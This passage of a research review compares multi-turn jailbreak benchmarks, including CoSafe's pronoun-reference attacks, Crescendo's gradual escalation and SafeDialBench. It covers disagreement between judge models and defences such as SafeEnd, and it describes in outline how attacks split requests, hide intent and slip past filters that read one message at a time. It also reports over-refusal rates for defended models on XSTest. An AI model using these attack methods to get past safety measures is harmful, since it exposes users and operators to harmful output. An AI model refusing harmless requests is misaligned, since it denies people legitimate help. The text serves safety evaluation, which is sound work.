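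Yu and colleagues attribute the loss in helpfulness to refusals. Developers usually want a model to refuse harmful questions, so a lower helpfulness score on those questions is not much of a drawback. Users care more about how often a defence makes the model refuse harmless follow-up questions, but the researchers did not test any harmless follow-ups. They also didn't try the defences on the single prompts. A safety instruction might well remove a third of the harmful replies there too, which would make it a general improvement rather than a remedy for this particular attack.

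The choice of models also limits the test. Mistral's harmful rate had not risen in the dialogues, so the defences had no added risk to remove. ChatGLM3's rate had risen, and even with the safety instruction it was 9.1%, still above the 7.4% for questions alone. Alpaca and LLaMA2, whose harmful rates rose most, were not tested with either defence.

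## How CoSafe compares with other multi-turn safety tests

In CoSafe, the earlier turns name the subject that the last question refers to. Other multi-turn tests use the earlier turns differently. In an attack Zhou and colleagues published in February 2024, the user splits a harmful request into milder questions. Crescendo, an attack from April 2024, starts from an innocent topic and moves toward a harmful one in small steps. In the Red Queen dataset of dialogues, the user conceals the purpose of the request. MHJ collects conversations with human attackers, who could change their approach after each reply. According to Song and colleagues, Red Queen combines 1,400 harmful requests with 40 templates, while MHJ has only 537 conversations, some as long as 34 turns.

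These methods overlap, because people refer back to earlier turns in almost any long conversation. The title of the Crescendo paper, "Great, Now Write an Article About That", contains such a reference. CoSafe differs by studying the references themselves.

### Was CoSafe first?

Yu and colleagues write in *CoSafe* that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study the safety of language models in multi-turn dialogue coreference. Eight months earlier, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already tested safety over several turns in *SC-Safety*. They gave 13 models 4,912 pairs of Chinese questions, each an opening question and a follow-up, and most of the models scored lower on the follow-ups. *CoSafe* does not discuss this work.

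Yu and colleagues' claim appears to be correct for tests built around coreference, though SC-Safety leaves some doubt. Cao and colleagues cite SC-Safety beside CoSafe as a source for "reference attacks", one of the attack types in their benchmark SafeDialBench. But their own comparison of benchmarks marks SC-Safety as having no jailbreak attack. The attack types that Xu and colleagues list are reverse prompting, goal hijacking, unsafe role play and unsafe topics, and the follow-up in their worked example makes sense without the opening question. Some of SC-Safety's 4,912 follow-ups probably contain an "it" or a "that", as ordinary follow-ups do, but Xu and colleagues did not study the effect of these words.

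### Fixed and live dialogue

CoSafe gives every tested model the same earlier conversation, including the assistant's replies. MultiBreak, the benchmark by Song and colleagues, fixes only the user's messages and lets the tested model write its own replies. In Crescendo, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. For SafeDialBench, human annotators wrote the user's messages during live conversations with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, and the researchers then used the recorded conversations as fixed history for other models. The attacks were usually adapted to a different model from the one being tested.

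Song and colleagues checked whether fixed user messages make conversations disjointed by having GPT-4.1-mini rate how naturally each conversation flowed, from 0 to 1. MultiBreak's conversations scored 0.95 when the tested model was GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 when it was Llama-3.1-8B. ActorAttack, a live attack, scored 0.88 and 0.76 respectively, so the fixed messages did not consistently make conversations less natural.

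A more serious problem with fixed datasets is that they can end up in a model's training data. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models*, give this as one reason for building CogSafe, in which a language model plays the user and writes new questions for each test. CoSafe's dialogues have been public since 2024, and its source questions since 2023. A developer who trained on them could get a low harmful rate on CoSafe without making the model safer in general. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility makes a very low harmful rate on a recent model harder to interpret.

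In CogSafe, Zhang and colleagues count every turn after an unsafe reply as unsafe too, so the share of safe conversations can never rise. It fell from 84% at the first turn to 54% at the fifth for ChatGPT-4o, and from 99% to 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each turn carried the same risk as the first, 41% of ChatGPT-4o's conversations would still be safe after five turns, fewer than the actual 54%. For Claude the figure would be 97%, more than the actual 92%. Only Claude's result suggests that later turns were riskier than the first.

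Live tests are also harder to compare, because every model gets a different conversation and some attackers get more attempts than others. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions and found that limits on turns and retries, as well as the choice of judge, substantially changed the ranking. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) found that success depended more on how the attacker spread the harmful purpose across turns than on extra text or queries, so adding turns to CoSafe's dialogues would not necessarily make them a harder test.

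### Reference attacks in SafeDialBench

SafeDialBench, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, has 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese. Each has 3 to 10 turns and uses one of seven types of attack. Its reference attacks replace the harmful subject with pronouns and neutral descriptions, so they change the wording as well as the reference.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on SafeDialBench. For their main results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the model identified the risk, handled it and kept to a safe position. Each dialogue received the score of its lowest-scoring turn, and a score below 7 counted as a successful attack. This standard is strict, since a 5 or 6 counts as "satisfactory" in the scoring guide for fairness, for example. Longer dialogues also have more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 5% chance of scoring below 7, the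 attack would succeed in 14% of three-turn dialogues and 40% of ten-turn dialogues. SafeDialBench's success rates are therefore not comparable with CoSafe's harmful rates.

Reference attacks were among the least effective types on four strong models: GLM4-9B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat, MoonShot-v1 and ChatGPT-4o. An appendix table gives success rates for another group of four models, which also includes ChatGPT-4o. It compares reference attacks with Crescendo and with "purpose reverse", an attack that exploits models' difficulty with negation.

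| Model | Reference attack | Purpose reverse | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 29% | 78% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22% | 72% | 55% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 46% | 69% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% | 81% | 50% |

Reference attacks averaged 33% and purpose reverse averaged 75%. But on ChatGPT-4o, reference attacks worked about as well as most other types. When Cao and colleagues rescored a sample of dialogues with three versions of the scoring prompt, ChatGPT-4o averaged 5.43 under reference attacks, lower than under five of the other six types. It may therefore be more vulnerable to reference attacks than the main results suggest.

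Cao and colleagues infer from the success rates that recent safety improvements have partly mitigated coreference attacks. But all four models in the table came out in 2024, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attacks worked better on earlier models. The attacks may never have worked well on some models, since in CoSafe, Mistral was no less safe in the dialogues than when it received the questions alone.

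The rescored sample allows a rough comparison of older and newer models by average score rather than success rate. Under reference attacks, Qwen-7B-Chat from 2023 averaged 7.44, and its 2024 successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 7.57. The 14B versions scored 7.47 and 7.48. ChatGLM3-6B, one of CoSafe's five models, scored 7.32, and the later GLM4-9B-Chat scored 7.51. These gains are small, since changing the scoring prompt alone could move a score by up to 0.16. ChatGPT-4o scored far below all the 2023 models. The evidence for partial mitigation is therefore weak.

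### CoSafe on newer models

In May 2026, Song and colleagues published results for seven newer models on CoSafe's dialogues. The table shows the usual attack success rate, with one attempt per item, according to two judges.

| Tested model | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 5.9% | 55.7% |
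| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 51.9% |

The judges disagree widely. If all 1,400 dialogues were used, Llama Guard flagged about 8 of GPT-5's replies as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini flagged about 727. DeepSeek is the least safe of the seven models according to Llama Guard and the safest according to GPT-4o-mini. The newest model tested is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

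One likely reason is that the judges use different criteria. Llama Guard classifies replies by whether they contain unsafe content. GPT-4o-mini is prompted to judge whether the reply satisfies the user's request, with a rule that benign replies don't count. If GPT-4o-mini applied that rule loosely, it would count good, safe answers as successful attacks. Many of CoSafe's source questions allow such answers, and more capable models would give more of them. Llama Guard could classify harmful replies as safe if it failed to connect "it" with the harmful subject.

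Song and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on replies to MultiBreak's dialogues, not CoSafe's. They report only rates, so the counts below are inferred; the rates are consistent with a sample of 149 replies per model. The caption lists the GPT judge as GPT-4.1-mini, although the main experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

| Tested model | Harmful replies | Found by Llama Guard | Found by GPT judge | Harmless replies | Llama Guard false alarms | GPT judge false alarms |
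|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 134 | 109 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 140 | 114 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| LLaMA3.1 | 108 | 98 | 28 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini | 104 | 79 | 93 | 45 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 107 | 127 | 11 | 0 | 2 |

The GPT judge missed nearly all the harmful replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3, which may be why these models look relatively safe in the CoSafe results judged by GPT-4o-mini. It was more accurate than Llama Guard for Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, but not for every model.

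The results for GPT-4.1-mini show that these error rates can't simply be carried over to CoSafe. Llama Guard found 78% of the harmful replies and raised no false alarms, so its 1.9% on CoSafe would correspond to a true rate of about 2.5%. The GPT judge found 92% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, so its 55.2% would correspond to about 50%. These estimates can't both be right, so at least one judge must behave differently on CoSafe. The 18% is especially uncertain because it comes from only 11 harmless replies. Its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 48%, and at the upper end false alarms alone could account for most of the 55.2%. Resolving the disagreement would require human labels for a sample of the CoSafe replies.

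The choice of judge also affects whether CoSafe looks like a weak attack. With Llama Guard as the judge, CoSafe's dialogues succeeded less often than MHJ's on all seven models, but with GPT-4o-mini they succeeded more often on DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-5.

Allowing ten attempts per item raised the rates. Llama Guard's figure for LLaMA3.1-8B, for example, rose from 6.3% to 23.8%, although false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. CoSafe's questions were not also tested as single prompts, so these results do not show whether the dialogues made any of the models less safe.

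### Why MultiBreak's own rates are higher

MultiBreak's own dialogues succeeded far more often. On the first five models in the table, the rates were 68% to 83% according to Llama Guard and 27% to 80% according to GPT-4o-mini.

Part of the difference comes from how the dialogues were selected. Yu and colleagues did not select CoSafe's dialogues for success, but Song and colleagues kept a newly generated dialogue only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its trials on a group of open models. The judges for this selection included Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, which also produced the final scores. The CoSafe dialogues in Song and colleagues' starting data also had to have succeeded on at least two of seven closed models.

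An additional experiment suggests how much selection matters. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests and used their trained generators to turn them into dialogues of two to six turns. These succeeded 15% to 21% of the time on DeepSeek, Qwen3 and LLaMA3.1, compared with 68% to 83% for the finished benchmark under Llama Guard. The new requests were deliberately unlike the old ones, which may explain some of the gap, but selection probably explains much of it. The selected dialogues do work on other models, though. GPT-4.1-mini was not used in the selection, and the dialogues still succeeded 75% of the time on it under Llama Guard.

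### Defences since 2024

Safety filters that read one message at a time can miss what a pronoun refers to. Li and colleagues argue more generally that such filters are inadequate against multi-turn attacks, and that a monitor may need access to the whole conversation or several linked ones.

Researchers have tested several newer defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including X-Boundary and NBF-LLM (both 2025), though not with CoSafe's dialogues. MTSA (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to withstand multi-turn attacks, and MUSE takes a similar approach. SafeEnd, from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), requires no training and adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's message.

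| Defence | Attack or benchmark | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Boundary | SafeDialBench | 58% | 38% |
| NBF-LLM | SafeDialBench | 58% | 38% |
| X-Boundary | MultiBreak | 62.1% | 18.1% |
| NBF-LLM | MultiBreak | 62.1% | 24.0% |
| MTSA | Crescendo | 77.0% | 34.5% |
| MUSE | Crescendo | 77.0% | 31.0% |
| SafeEnd | Crescendo | 77.0% | 0.0% |

The SafeDialBench results come from 50 dialogues, so each rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. SafeDialBench includes reference attacks, but Cao and colleagues do not separately report how the defences affect them.

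SafeEnd had the largest effect by far, and it also reduced Crescendo's success rate to zero on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The example's position was crucial. Chen and colleagues found that placing it at the start of the conversation reduced Crescendo's success rate on Llama only from 77.0% to 71.5%. SafeEnd's success makes it more plausible that some of the benefit of CoSafe's step-by-step defence came from its refusal example.

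*Cognitive Analysis Graph-Guided Multi-Turn Safety Enhancement for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach. Its system retrieves safety-related information from earlier turns and combines it with an analysis of the current question. This seems well suited to coreference.

Defences can also make models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that a cautious model may mistake for harmful ones, Llama refused 9.0% of prompts without a defence, 9.2% with SafeEnd and 28.0% with MUSE. XSTest consists of single prompts, so these figures do not measure how often a defended model would refuse a harmless follow-up such as the question about the sourdough starter.
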